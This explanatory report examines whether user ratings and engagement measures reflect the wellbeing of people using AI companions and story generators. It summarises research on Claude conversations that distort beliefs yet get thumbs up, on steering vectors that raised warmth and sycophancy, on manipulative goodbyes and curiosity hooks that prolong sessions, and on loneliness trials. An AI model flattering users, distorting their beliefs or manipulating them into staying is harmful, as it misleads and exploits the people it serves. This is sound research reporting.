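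Jessie's "one more thing" works the same way as the voice behind the cellar door, but a reader who opens a ghost story has asked for suspense and can expect the voice to matter later in the story. The participants had asked to leave, and Jessie had nothing in particular to tell them. A cliffhanger is more like Jessie's reply when it comes just after the reader has typed that they are going to bed.

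### Thumbs up for conversations that may mislead

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined whether ratings conflict with users' longer-term interests in real use of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, using software that keeps individual conversations private.

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three risks. A conversation could distort someone's beliefs, for example if Claude agreed that the government was plotting against them. It could also distort their value judgements if they let Claude decide whether they were a good person, or their actions if they had Claude write their messages to a partner and sent them unchanged. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level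 of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

Sharma and colleagues call these risks "disempowerment potential" because they could seldom tell from a transcript whether the user was misled. They looked separately for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. Severe potential was rare, and its most common kind, severe distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%.

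The ratings data came from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three risks, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than the average rated conversation.

The pattern changed when there were signs of harm. Conversations in which users seemed to have acted against their values, or adopted judgements that weren't their own, received a much smaller share of thumbs up than average. Many of these users had expressed regret. In the December conversations, for instance, some people sent a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". But conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief still received an above-average share of thumbs up, and most of those users went on believing it.

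The ratings are low partly because researchers looked for users who expressed regret, and such users are likely to be dissatisfied. The ratings are still useful because these users had seen some of the consequences before the conversation ended, so their ratings are a little like delayed ones. The ratings from people with false beliefs show why delay isn't enough, since someone who never learns they were misled has no reason to change their mind.

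Users rated whole conversations, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell how the same people would have rated a less compliant answer. People who bother to rate a conversation may also be unusual. Most of the conversations weren't entertainment, and a story in which a character insists that a house is haunted doesn't distort anyone's beliefs. The closest overlap with entertainment is in companion chatbots. In one group of conversations showing severe attachment, more than half the users described their romance with the AI as real rather than role-play.

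Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts written to elicit disempowering replies, choosing its highest-scored answers didn't make such replies much more or less common. A reward model based on broader criteria can therefore avoid the bias in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but this one didn't correct it.

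### The commercial argument and the case for retention

In the Kleinberg model, a company that wants only to please its users can still harm them. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that companion companies also have a financial reason to harm them. People come to a companion app because they are lonely, and a user who stopped being lonely might stop paying. A company can therefore profit by prolonging the loneliness it offers to relieve. Muldoon and Parke call this the "engagement-wellbeing paradox".

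They support the argument with examples of how these companies make money. Many apps are free to start and charge for romantic or sexual content, so a stronger attachment can lead directly to a sale. Some users have received voice messages they had to pay to hear, with a note saying it felt intimate to send one for the first time. Replika's maker has aimed advertisements at lonely men and people with childhood trauma.

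How much a company gains from longer use depends on how it charges. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about $0.03 per hour of use through subscriptions and could earn five times as much with advertising like that on social media. For someone who spends 25 hours a week with a companion, revenue would rise from $0.75 to $3.75 a week. Under a subscription, a user pays the same for six chapters as for nine, and the extra three use more computing power, so the company mainly needs people to renew.

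Muldoon and Parke's article is theoretical and doesn't measure how often companies act on these incentives or how users fare. They concede that building something people value partly aligns companies' interests with users'.

Defenders of retention as a target can take that concession much further. Subscribers can cancel, and they seldom keep paying for something they dislike. Chai's retention rose most when its replies were both accepted and followed by more conversation, as we would expect if users were getting better replies. Manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to quit, so a company that plans to be in business in five years has good reason to avoid them, even if they prolong individual sessions.

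This is a good reply to the claim that commercial companies must harm their users, and it gives developers a reason to prefer retention over session length. But retention shows only that people expect returning to be better than staying away, and even that is doubtful for users who return out of habit. In the Kleinberg model, a reader who gains almost nothing from nine or ten chapters returns as reliably as one who gains 7. Fear of losing customers also doesn't rule out every kind of manipulation. Of the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues tested, the curiosity hook kept people talking longest, while the needy and coercive replies damaged the app's reputation most.

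Retention can also rise because a user's alternatives have got worse. Muldoon and Parke worry that companions will replace friendships and let people's social skills decline. Kleinberg and colleagues treat W, the value of time spent elsewhere, as fixed, but we can extend their example by letting it fall. When p is 0.85 and W is 1, the reader stays away. If they lose touch with friends and W drops to 0.5, a session becomes worth 4.67 more than the alternative, so they come back and read between ten and eleven chapters. Those chapters give them 10 in total, less than the 10.67 they used to get from the same hours without the app. The developer would record a returning user with long sessions, and the user could honestly call the app the best part of the evening.

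## What month-long studies of AI companions found

A companion chatbot could make someone's evenings more enjoyable, or it could gradually replace other things they used to do in the evening. To find out which, researchers have to follow users for weeks and compare them with people who had a different chatbot or none.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of this kind. It examined whether people who talk regularly to a warm, friendly model come to want it more while liking it less, as Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction describes for drugs.

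### Five degrees of warmth

Kirk and colleagues needed models that differed in warmth and as little else as possible. They trained a steering vector for Llama-3.1-70B. A steering vector is a list of numbers that software adds to a model's internal activity as it processes text. They trained it on thousands of pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply was formal and impersonal, and the other was "relationship-seeking", which means it might include jokes, expressions of feeling, mentions of experiences the model can't have had, or an interest in getting closer to the user. Training adjusted the numbers so that adding them favoured relationship-seeking replies and subtracting them favoured impersonal ones.

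A multiplier, λ (lambda), controls how strongly the vector steers the model. At 1, the software adds the whole vector, at −1 it subtracts it, and at 0 it leaves the model unchanged. The trials used settings of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Steering is more complicated than instructing the model to be friendly, but it is harder for users to override. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of warmth, compared with less than a quarter of a point for strongly steered models.

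Besides changing warmth, the vector raised scores on tests of sycophancy from 37% to 89% over a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. People who talked to the warmest models therefore also got more agreement, and the trials can't separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up and 1,996 had at least one conversation. They talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of the five settings, to conversations about either their emotional life or British policy, and to a model that either remembered earlier conversations or didn't. In a second trial, another 1,506 adults had one session, and about 87% answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

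### The appeal faded and the attachment grew

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the model was, from 0 to 100. In the first session, the two relationship-seeking settings scored 11 points higher than the two relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the lead had fallen to 4 points.

Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3.2 points over the month. Ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19 points per session, or about 3.6. So slightly more than half of the narrowing of the gap came from people growing to like the cold models, and the rest came from boredom with the warm ones.

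A developer who trains on first impressions would overestimate this advantage, because annotators who compare replies within one session, as Meta's did, would see nearly three times the advantage that regular users report a month later. By the twentieth session participants knew the model well, but their ratings were still immediate, covering the conversation they had just finished rather than the month as a whole.

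A warmth setting of 0.5 was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while people liked the warmest setting less. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and placed the typical 2025 model at about 0.28, more than halfway from neutral to the most appealing setting.

Every Friday, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Kirk and colleagues call this sadness separation distress and use it as their main measure of wanting. It averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models than with relationship-avoiding ones. People who had talked to relationship-seeking models also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

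Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that excitement also fades and attachment deepens in many good marriages. They are more worried about AI companions because participants felt less understood as the weeks passed, and the decline was faster with the warmer models. Even so, people with a warm model felt better understood on average than people with a cold one.

Separation distress rose in every group, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model. At the end, the researchers told them that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye or finish immediately. Participants earned nothing extra for staying, yet 44% chose to say goodbye, with odds about twice as high as after a single session. That may reflect attachment, or just politeness towards a model they had talked to 20 times.

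### Wanting more while liking less

Averages can't show whether the same people lost interest and grew attached. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated a trend in liking and a trend in wanting for each participant, and sorted people by the direction of the two:

| Liking over the month | Wanting over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |
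| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |

Liking and wanting moved together for nearly two-thirds of participants. Another 23.0% came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues were looking for this pattern, which they regard as a signal that dependency is forming.

This is not an addiction rate. The sorting used only the direction of each trend, so it grouped people whose liking slipped by a point with people who had come to find the conversations tedious. Sadness about the end of the study would also have raised many people's wanting in the last week, and that sadness is milder than the urge that brings a rat back to an electrified rod.

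To find out how much the model's warmth contributed, Kirk and colleagues calculated a number needed to harm. Epidemiologists use this figure for the number of people who must be exposed to something for one extra person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

One additional person showed the pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, a risk difference of about 4.3 percentage points. Given the reported odds ratio of 1.28, roughly 25% of people with relationship-seeking models showed the pattern, compared with 21% of people with relationship-avoiding models. Most of the 23.0% who showed the pattern would therefore probably have shown it with a relationship-avoiding model too. The evidence for the difference is also borderline. The test looked only for an increase, and its p-value of 0.025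 would be 0.05 in a test that looked for a change in either direction.

The result is stronger for the combination that most resembles a companion app. The harmful outcome occurred in roughly 27% of people who discussed their feelings with a warm model, compared with roughly 18% of people who discussed policy with a cold one. The number needed to harm is therefore 11, meaning one additional case for every 11 people.

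### No detectable gain in health

Participants answered standard questionnaires about mood, anxiety, loneliness and social ties before and after the month, and Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. The difference in emotional health between participants who used warm models and those who used cold ones was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Social health was 0.04 standard deviations higher with warm models, but this difference was not statistically significant. With intervals this narrow, a large average benefit or harm from warmth is very unlikely.

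But this comparison is between two kinds of AI, so the difference would be zero even if talking to any model for a month helped or harmed everyone equally. The closest thing to a group without AI was the second trial, whose participants had one session and then none for a month. Compared with them, people who spent the month discussing emotional topics had about the same emotional health, and people who discussed policy had slightly better emotional health, by 0.09 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues recruited both groups from the same pool but did not randomly assign people to the trials, so other differences between the groups could explain these results.

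The main trial assigned conversation topics at random. People who discussed their feelings ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed policy. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations took up time people could have used better, rather than being harmful in themselves.

The participants were also unlike most people who get attached to a companion. Only 4% had been using AI daily for company or emotional support. The researchers paid participants £12 an hour and set the length of the chats. Someone who designs and names a character and talks to it for three hours a night might respond quite differently. No participants talked to a character in a story. The model's memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes. This is surprising because researchers often blame memory for attachment, but four weeks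 of short chats produced little for the model to store.

### Trials against something other than another chatbot

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, studied whether AI conversations make people better or worse off. They asked a randomly chosen half of a group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, and compared them with the other half, who kept to their normal habits. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, 12,365 people took part.

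The group that had the conversations rated them as pleasant but became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family.

Because the request was randomly assigned, this is good evidence that it made people worse off on average, but weaker evidence about why. Everyone in the treated group knew what the researchers had asked them to do, and having to discuss one's problems every day might lower anyone's mood, whether or not the discussion is with a computer. Fréget has a similar suspicion, and told Osmonbekov that some AI conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, and leave a person slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody.

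The effects may also be small. The researchers calculated in their plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, that they could reliably detect an average change of 0.06 standard deviations. A change that small matters across a population, but few individuals would notice it.

Small trials can't detect such effects. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days with either a companion chatbot or text-based word games. It found no significant effect on social health, a result compatible with no effect or with a change of up to 0.06 in either direction.

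According to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned 296 students to two weeks of daily contact with a supportive chatbot, texting with another student picked at random, or writing in a journal. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, although it expressed more empathy than the human partners did. In UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, Li suggests that people also need to give support, and a chatbot doesn't need any.

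Afterwards, the students who had texted a person were the most likely to keep it up, followed by those with the chatbot and then those with the journal, which doesn't suggest that the chatbot had hooked them. In this case, the activity with the most continued engagement also did best on the measure of loneliness.

In the best-known trial, which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran in 2025, 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Researchers randomly assigned them to type or to speak with one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. On average, participants were less lonely at the end than at the start. But every group used a chatbot, so the researchers can't tell whether it caused the change.

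News coverage focused on another result, that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people have more reason to keep talking. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, Cathy Mengying Fang, one of the researchers, cautions against concluding that more use necessarily harms people.

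The randomised part of that trial does fit with the others. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people assigned to open-ended conversations. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, conversations about emotional topics led to slightly worse emotional health than conversations about policy. The French participants got lonelier after a month of personal conversations. The effects were small wherever the researchers reported their size, and each trial compared personal conversation with something different. Still, what people talk about may matter more for their health than how warm the model is. That would be mildly reassuring about entertainment such as ghost stories, unless the reader starts talking to the characters about their own personal problems.

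### Following people who chose their companions

Researchers can't randomly assign people to fall in love with a chatbot, so they have to observe existing users. The main difficulty is then working out whether users' unhappiness began before or after they started using the companion.

Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI for *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026). Of these, 244 also donated their chats, nearly 465,000 messages in total according to ICT&Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users*. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use the chatbots for companionship, and using them this way was associated with lower wellbeing. The association was stronger among people who used the chatbots intensively, disclosed a lot about themselves and had little support from other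 people, according to an earlier version of the paper, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025).

A single survey can't show which came first. The survey also counted entertainment, meaning use for fun or to pass the time, separately from companionship, so the finding doesn't apply to everyone who role-plays for fun on the same app.

Repeated surveys can at least show the order of events. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one of four surveys, and 979 answered all four. In each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had used chatbots for social purposes, a broad category that included asking for advice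 about life decisions.

People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. On a broader measure of social connection, less connected people also turned to chatbots more, but using chatbots didn't predict a loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes this difference to connection being a more stable trait that is harder to shift in either direction. The isolation result, which rests on a single question, could also be a fluke. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory, and Folk told 404 Media that other changes in people's lives could be making them both lonelier and keener on chatbots.

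*Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 people who had already chosen to use Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Sustained use predicted lower wellbeing, and a decline in contact with other people accounted for the link, as we would expect if the app were replacing time with friends. But 63% of the original group did not answer the second survey, and users whose lives had improved might have been especially likely to lose interest in a study about chatbots.

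Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, tried to get closer to cause and effect without an experiment. They found 3,451 Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika", and collected everything each had posted in the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. For comparison they used about 13,000 people from forums about Alexa and Google Assistant, and about 17,000 from forums about films and cute animals. They matched people who, judging by their earlier posts, had been about equally likely to take up Replika, and then calculated a difference in differences:

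effect = (change among Replika users) − (change among matched users)

For example, if the share of posts about loneliness rose by three percentage points among Replika users and by one among the matched users, the estimated effect would be two points. Subtracting the matched users' change removes trends that affect both groups, such as a rise in loneliness during a pandemic winter.

After joining, Replika users wrote more about emotions and other people, and their posts became more readable, but they also used more language associated with grief, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. In 15 interviews, companion users described emotional support and practice for real conversations, but also over-reliance and withdrawal from people.

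Yuan and colleagues present these as causal estimates, but they are causal only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is doubtful. Someone who joins a Replika forum in the month of a divorce would probably have written more about loneliness that year anyway, and their earlier posts might not show any sign of it. Some of the grief may also be about Replika itself. Its maker removed erotic role-play in February 2023, early in the period the researchers used to find users, and many people described the change as a bereavement.

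### How relief and no lasting gain can both be true

The month-long trials seem to contradict some careful experiments on single conversations. Julian De Freitas, who also led the study of manipulative goodbyes, reports with his colleagues in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person. People also tended to underestimate how much it would help.

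Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* reports that the effect of 15-minute conversations on loneliness depended on how the chatbot behaved. A useless chatbot had no effect, a helpful but unempathetic one reduced loneliness slightly, and a friendly, empathetic one reduced it most. The relief recurred when people talked to the friendly chatbot every day for a week. These experiments had comparison groups, so this result is also causal. In a passage quoted by Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas and colleagues limit their claim to momentary feelings over a day and a week.

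De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt just before and just after a conversation, while the French researchers asked about people's lives at the end of the month. Li and colleagues found both results in the same students. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, the students' negative mood fell right after they used the chatbot, but they were no less lonely after two weeks.

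As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose a companion lowers someone's loneliness by 8 points out of 100, and half of the remaining relief wears off every hour. A survey right after the conversation would record the full 8 points, but the average relief over 24 hours would be only about 0.5 points, which would be hard to detect in a monthly survey.

Suppose the same person skips one dinner a week with friends because they have already had a nice chat, and that the dinner would have lowered their loneliness by 8 points for a whole day. Missing it raises their average loneliness over the week by about 1.1 points. The person is then about 0.7 points lonelier overall, even though they feel better after every conversation. The French participants' solitary dinners are consistent with this, although the trial doesn't establish that the missed company caused the loneliness.

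In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed their feelings were in a better mood after talking with warm models than with cold ones, but this benefit declined over the month.

A hedonist would still count the half-point gain. A user who has a pleasant fifteen minutes every evening and is otherwise unchanged has had a slightly better month, though an end-of-month questionnaire about life in general will probably miss it. Finding no gain after a month means that the conversations didn't make people less lonely when the app was closed, as companies sometimes advertise they will. The conversations could still have been worthwhile.

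Chatbots may also be more worthwhile for people who have little human company to give up. Dunn compares them to crisps, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else. In a New York pilot programme that Osmonbekov mentions, nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, though without a comparison group, the decline could have had other causes. In the Character.AI survey, however, companionship use was associated with especially low wellbeing among people who had little human support. Companions may harm these people most, or these people may have been the unhappiest before they downloaded the app. Dunn says that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help people who are severely lonely.

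## Fiction and erotica, where later judgement can also mislead

A few days later, a reader knows how much sleep they lost by reading past midnight, but they have also had time to think about what sort of person stays up reading such things. People who believe they should read better books, or shouldn't read erotica at all, may mark down an evening's reading that did them no harm or mark up a book that bored them. A developer who trains a model on delayed ratings also trains it on these biases.

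### Pleasure and meaning

People want more from a story than pleasure. Oliver and Raney (2011), in *Entertainment as Pleasurable and Meaningful*, developed questionnaires to measure two motives for choosing entertainment. People with a strong hedonic motive want films to be fun, while those with a strong eudaimonic motive want insight into life and like films that challenge how they see the world. Four studies supported treating the motives as separate, so the same person can be high in both. Both motives were common among men and women and across age groups.

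A reader may therefore get little pleasure from the chapter where the brother dies and still value it. A developer who asks only "How much did you enjoy that?" will miss this, even if they wait a month to ask. But readers can often say straight away that a chapter moved them, so adding a question about that may help more than waiting longer.

Meaningful entertainment can also be fun. In *Video games as meaningful entertainment experiences*, Oliver, Bowman and colleagues randomly assigned 512 people to recall either a particularly fun game or a particularly meaningful one, and enjoyment was high in both groups. However, few people would choose a game they had abandoned out of boredom as a particularly meaningful one, so the result is weak evidence about games that were designed to be meaningful but failed.

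### Guilt that spoils a rest

Many people turn to entertainment in the evening to recover from the day. Leonard Reinecke, Tilo Hartmann and Allison Eden asked 471 people how they had felt after work or school the day before and what media they had then used. According to Mainz University's *Using media as a stress reducer after a tough day at work*, the most exhausted people were more inclined to see their viewing or gaming as procrastination, and they felt guilty about it and recovered less.

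The researchers suspect that guilt keeps people from resting well. But this was a survey, and The Psychologist points out that poor rest could instead cause the guilt. If an evening of television leaves someone as tired as before, they may conclude that they wasted it and feel guilty.

A newer study has the same limitation but gives more detail. For *Intellectual Television Harms Relaxation, Games Help Us Detach?*, Grady, Ellithorpe and colleagues (2026) asked 205 students and 202 other American adults about the last time they had used media within an hour of falling asleep. Participants rated their guilt from 0 to 10, and rated how relaxed, detached from their problems and in control of their time they had felt. Guilt averaged only 2.2. Each extra point of guilt went with 0.45 points less relaxation, 0.31 less detachment and 0.22 less sense of control.

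Some guilt is informative, like that of a student who reads all night before an exam. But a developer can also create guilt. Suppose an app tells readers at one in the morning how long they have been reading. If guilt spoils rest, the message will make some happy readers feel guilty and stop relaxing, and they will later rate the night lower. The developer could then mistake the effect of the message for evidence that late reading is bad for people.

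### Worthy stories that nobody wants to read

Grady and colleagues also had coders judge how demanding the media were. Intellectually challenging content, such as a film with many characters or timelines to follow, was associated with 0.84 points less relaxation. Emotionally challenging content had no reliable effect. The result for intellectual challenge is barely statistically significant, and the coders could classify the content of only 192 of the 555 uses of media. Still, it suggests how a model trained on later approval could go wrong. If readers are proud of having followed a difficult plot, the model might add a third timeline to the ghost story when they want to relax.

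Quickflix customers may have added serious films such as *Kokoda Frontline* to their lists out of pride, and people who answer a survey with the same idea of good taste in mind will favour such films again.

Missing answers can have the same effect even if every reader is honest. Suppose a developer offers a solemn family saga to 100 readers and a ghost story to another 100, and a week later asks those who finished whether they are glad they read it:

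| Story | Finished | Glad a week later | Glad, as a share of those who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family saga | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Ghost story | 70 | 42 | 60% |

If the developer compares only readers who finished, the saga scores higher. A model trained on that comparison would write more sagas, although four in five readers gave up on this one. The developer should count everyone who was offered each story, which puts the ghost story ahead, with 42 glad readers to the saga's 16.

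Letting the reader's request determine what kind of story the model writes also helps. Later ratings can then be used to judge which of two ghost stories was better, without teaching the model that someone who asked for a ghost story would have been better off with a saga.

### How readers judge fiction written by AI

Recent studies of AI fiction show that the verdict depends heavily on who the reader is. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) collected 10,920 judgements from 28 readers with training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers, who compared pairs of passages by human writers and AI models. When the researchers gave the models only instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages. Their odds of choosing the AI passage were about a sixth of their odds of choosing the human one for faithfulness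 to an author's style, and about an eighth for quality. General readers had no clear preference on style and favoured the AI on quality, choosing its passages in 50–62% of comparisons, depending on the model. As the title indicates, however, readers preferred the output of models trained on copyrighted books to that of expert writers.

The general readers also disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers. A reward model fitted to the general readers' average choice would therefore poorly predict what any one of them liked.

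*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes a similar split in earlier research. Ordinary readers often preferred AI writing, in one study even to Shakespeare's, while critics and other experts consistently favoured human authors. Neither group's taste is necessarily what readers would endorse on reflection. An expert may notice a stale phrase that a general reader would notice only after a month of nightly chapters, or may care about things that the general reader never will.

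Readers' judgement of a story can also depend on who they think wrote it. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) compared exercises in style by the French writer Raymond Queneau with GPT-4's versions of them. Judges saw each pair without labels, with the correct labels or with the labels swapped. The text stayed the same, so any change in preference came from the labels. Both human and AI judges were biased towards the version labelled as human-written.

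*Know Your Author* (2026), a preregistered experiment on short fiction with about 250 readers, didn't find a reliable effect of authorship labels on readers' evaluations. Stories labelled as human averaged 4.72 on the evaluation index, those labelled as AI averaged 4.52, and unlabelled stories averaged 4.37. If the researchers divided readers evenly among the three groups, each had about 85 people, too few to rule out a modest bias.

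People who use a story generator know that a machine wrote the chapter, but they may care about that more when they later judge whether the evening was well spent than while they are reading and want to know what happens next. This later concern could be a considered objection or simple snobbery. One way to find out is to ask whether they would think less of the same chapter if a friend had written it.

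These studies recorded people's reactions to something they had just read. None reports a follow-up with the same readers weeks later, so they can't show whether readers forget AI fiction sooner or tire of it as Kirk and colleagues' participants tired of warm chatbots.

### Moral disapproval and the feeling of being addicted

For erotica, the main bias in later judgement is shame. Weighing enjoyment against later judgement is appropriate only for adults. Developers must exclude erotic content for minors and any sexual content about minors, whatever users enjoy or later approve of. Firm refusal is possible, since ChatGPT's refusal of explicit sexual role-play held up in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which was based on more than 4,000 test prompts and updated in October 2026. The institute still rated the product an unacceptable risk for under-18s because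 other protections failed.

Many adults use pornography while believing that it is wrong. Psychologists call this moral incongruence. Grubbs, Perry and colleagues, in *Pornography Problems Due to Moral Incongruence*, pooled studies of how strongly users felt that their pornography use was a problem, for example that they were addicted or out of control. They then calculated how closely this feeling was related to three other things. A correlation of 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one:

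| Related to feeling that one's use is a problem | Correlation | Samples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral incongruence | 0.58 | 7 | 3,408 |
| Religiousness | 0.30 | 13 | 6,642 |
| Amount of use | 0.27 | 10 | 5,192 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 34% for moral incongruence and 7% for amount of use. In one of the studies, students at a religious university felt more compulsive about pornography than students at a secular one, although they used it less. Another study followed 146 students and 211 other adults for a year. Those who disapproved of pornography more at the start reported more problems at the end, but how much they used it at the start did not significantly predict later problems.

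Grubbs and colleagues propose that people can come to feel they have a problem with pornography in two ways, by losing control of their use or by doing something they think is wrong. Both can be painful, but they call for different help. Among patients in treatment for compulsive sexual behaviour, religiousness was unrelated to the severity of their symptoms. This suggests that moral disapproval explains who feels addicted in the general population better than it explains who has lost control.

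The correlation of 0.58 probably overstates the role of disapproval. Several of the studies used a questionnaire that counts distress about pornography as part of the problem, and people who think they are doing wrong will naturally be distressed. The wording of the question matters too. Fight the New Drug, an anti-pornography campaign group, quotes a study in which people answered yes or no to whether they were addicted. Being male and heavier daily use were the best predictors of a yes, though moral incongruence still contributed.

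Later research supports a role for both. *Evaluating Pornography Problems Due to Moral Incongruence Model* (Lewczuk, Glica et al., 2020) found that loss of control, habits of use and moral incongruence each contributed separately to people's sense of being addicted. *A global investigation of the Moral Incongruence Model of Pornography Use* (Bőthe, Michaud et al., 2026) found the same pattern across genders, religions and cultures. *Identification and comprehensive characterization of moral disapproval and behavioral dysregulation-based pornography-use profiles* (2025) sorted 66,994 people in 42 countries into six groups by how often they used pornography, how much they disapproved of it and how problematic their use was. Two groups were at increased risk of problematic use, one with some moral disapproval and one with none.

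This research is about pornography in general, so applying it to generated erotica is an extrapolation. Someone who requests a scene may feel more responsible for it than someone who clicks on a video, but may also feel less guilty because a written scene involves no performers.

### How long the shame lasts

Shame after sex or pornography can be brief, so a rating depends on when the developer asks for it. In *Quantifying Opponent Process Dynamics in Pornography Use and Masturbation*, 22 people answered short surveys on their phones several times a day. Among those who disapproved more of their own use, shame and guilt rose and mood fell after they used pornography or masturbated. These feelings returned to their usual levels over the following hours. Those who disapproved less had weaker and less consistent rises in shame and guilt, and no drop in mood.

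The people who felt worse had shorter sessions with pornography, averaging 26 minutes compared with 62 for the others, yet the two groups had nearly identical scores for problematic use. The study is very small, and participants answered fewer than a third of the surveys. Most came from an anti-pornography forum, and all but two scored high for problematic use, so they were not typical users.

An invented example shows why it matters when users are asked for a rating. Suppose a user would rate an erotic story at 70 out of 100 if they felt no shame. Shame lowers the rating by 40 points at the end of the session, and this effect halves every three hours. The rating would be 30 straight away, 50 three hours later and almost 70 the next evening. The next evening is a better time to ask, because the shame has almost gone and the user also knows whether they were tired at work.

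Waiting won't remove a settled belief that erotica is wrong. The diary study tracked participants' feelings but not whether they thought a session had been worth having.

### What a model would learn from regret

Imagine one reader who spends twenty minutes a week on erotic stories, believes it is sinful and regrets it every time. Another spends four hours a night on them, has no moral objection and is about to lose their job. If the second reader hasn't connected the stories with the trouble at work, they may report no regret. A model trained to minimise regret would change a great deal for the first reader and nothing for the second.

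The model could also apply some readers' shame to everyone else. Suppose 30% of people who read gay romance regret it, mostly because of how they were brought up, compared with 10% of people who read straight romance. A reward model that scores stories by how often readers regret them would give gay romance lower scores, and the generator would start writing more straight couples. The 70% of gay romance readers who didn't regret it would then get less of it.

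Training can also reduce reported regret without making anyone better off. A character who tells the reader after each scene that there is nothing to be ashamed of might raise the reader's later rating. That could be kind to someone who is needlessly ashamed, but it would make the problem harder to notice for the reader who is about to lose their job.

### Separating shame from harm

A developer could ask users, before their first session, whether they think it is wrong for them to read erotica. They should ask at a calm moment, since arousal can shift people's answers about sex. When a user later regrets a session, the developer can ask why. The user may have been exhausted at work, spent more than they meant to, or found the story badly written. These are different complaints, and none is the same as thinking it was wrong to read erotica.

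With enough answers, a developer can estimate how much each cause contributes. A simple version would be:

regret = a + b × disapproval + c × hours of sleep lost

Suppose regret runs from 0 to 100, disapproval runs from 0 to 10, and the answers give a = 5, b = 4 and c = 12. A reader who disapproves as strongly as possible and loses half an hour of sleep has an expected regret of 5 + (4 × 10) + (12 × 0.5) = 51. A reader who doesn't disapprove and loses three hours has an expected regret of 5 + (4 × 0) + (12 × 3) = 41. The first reader's raw regret is higher, but with disapproval set to zero for both, the scores are 11 and 41, and the second reader is the one who needs a better place to stop.

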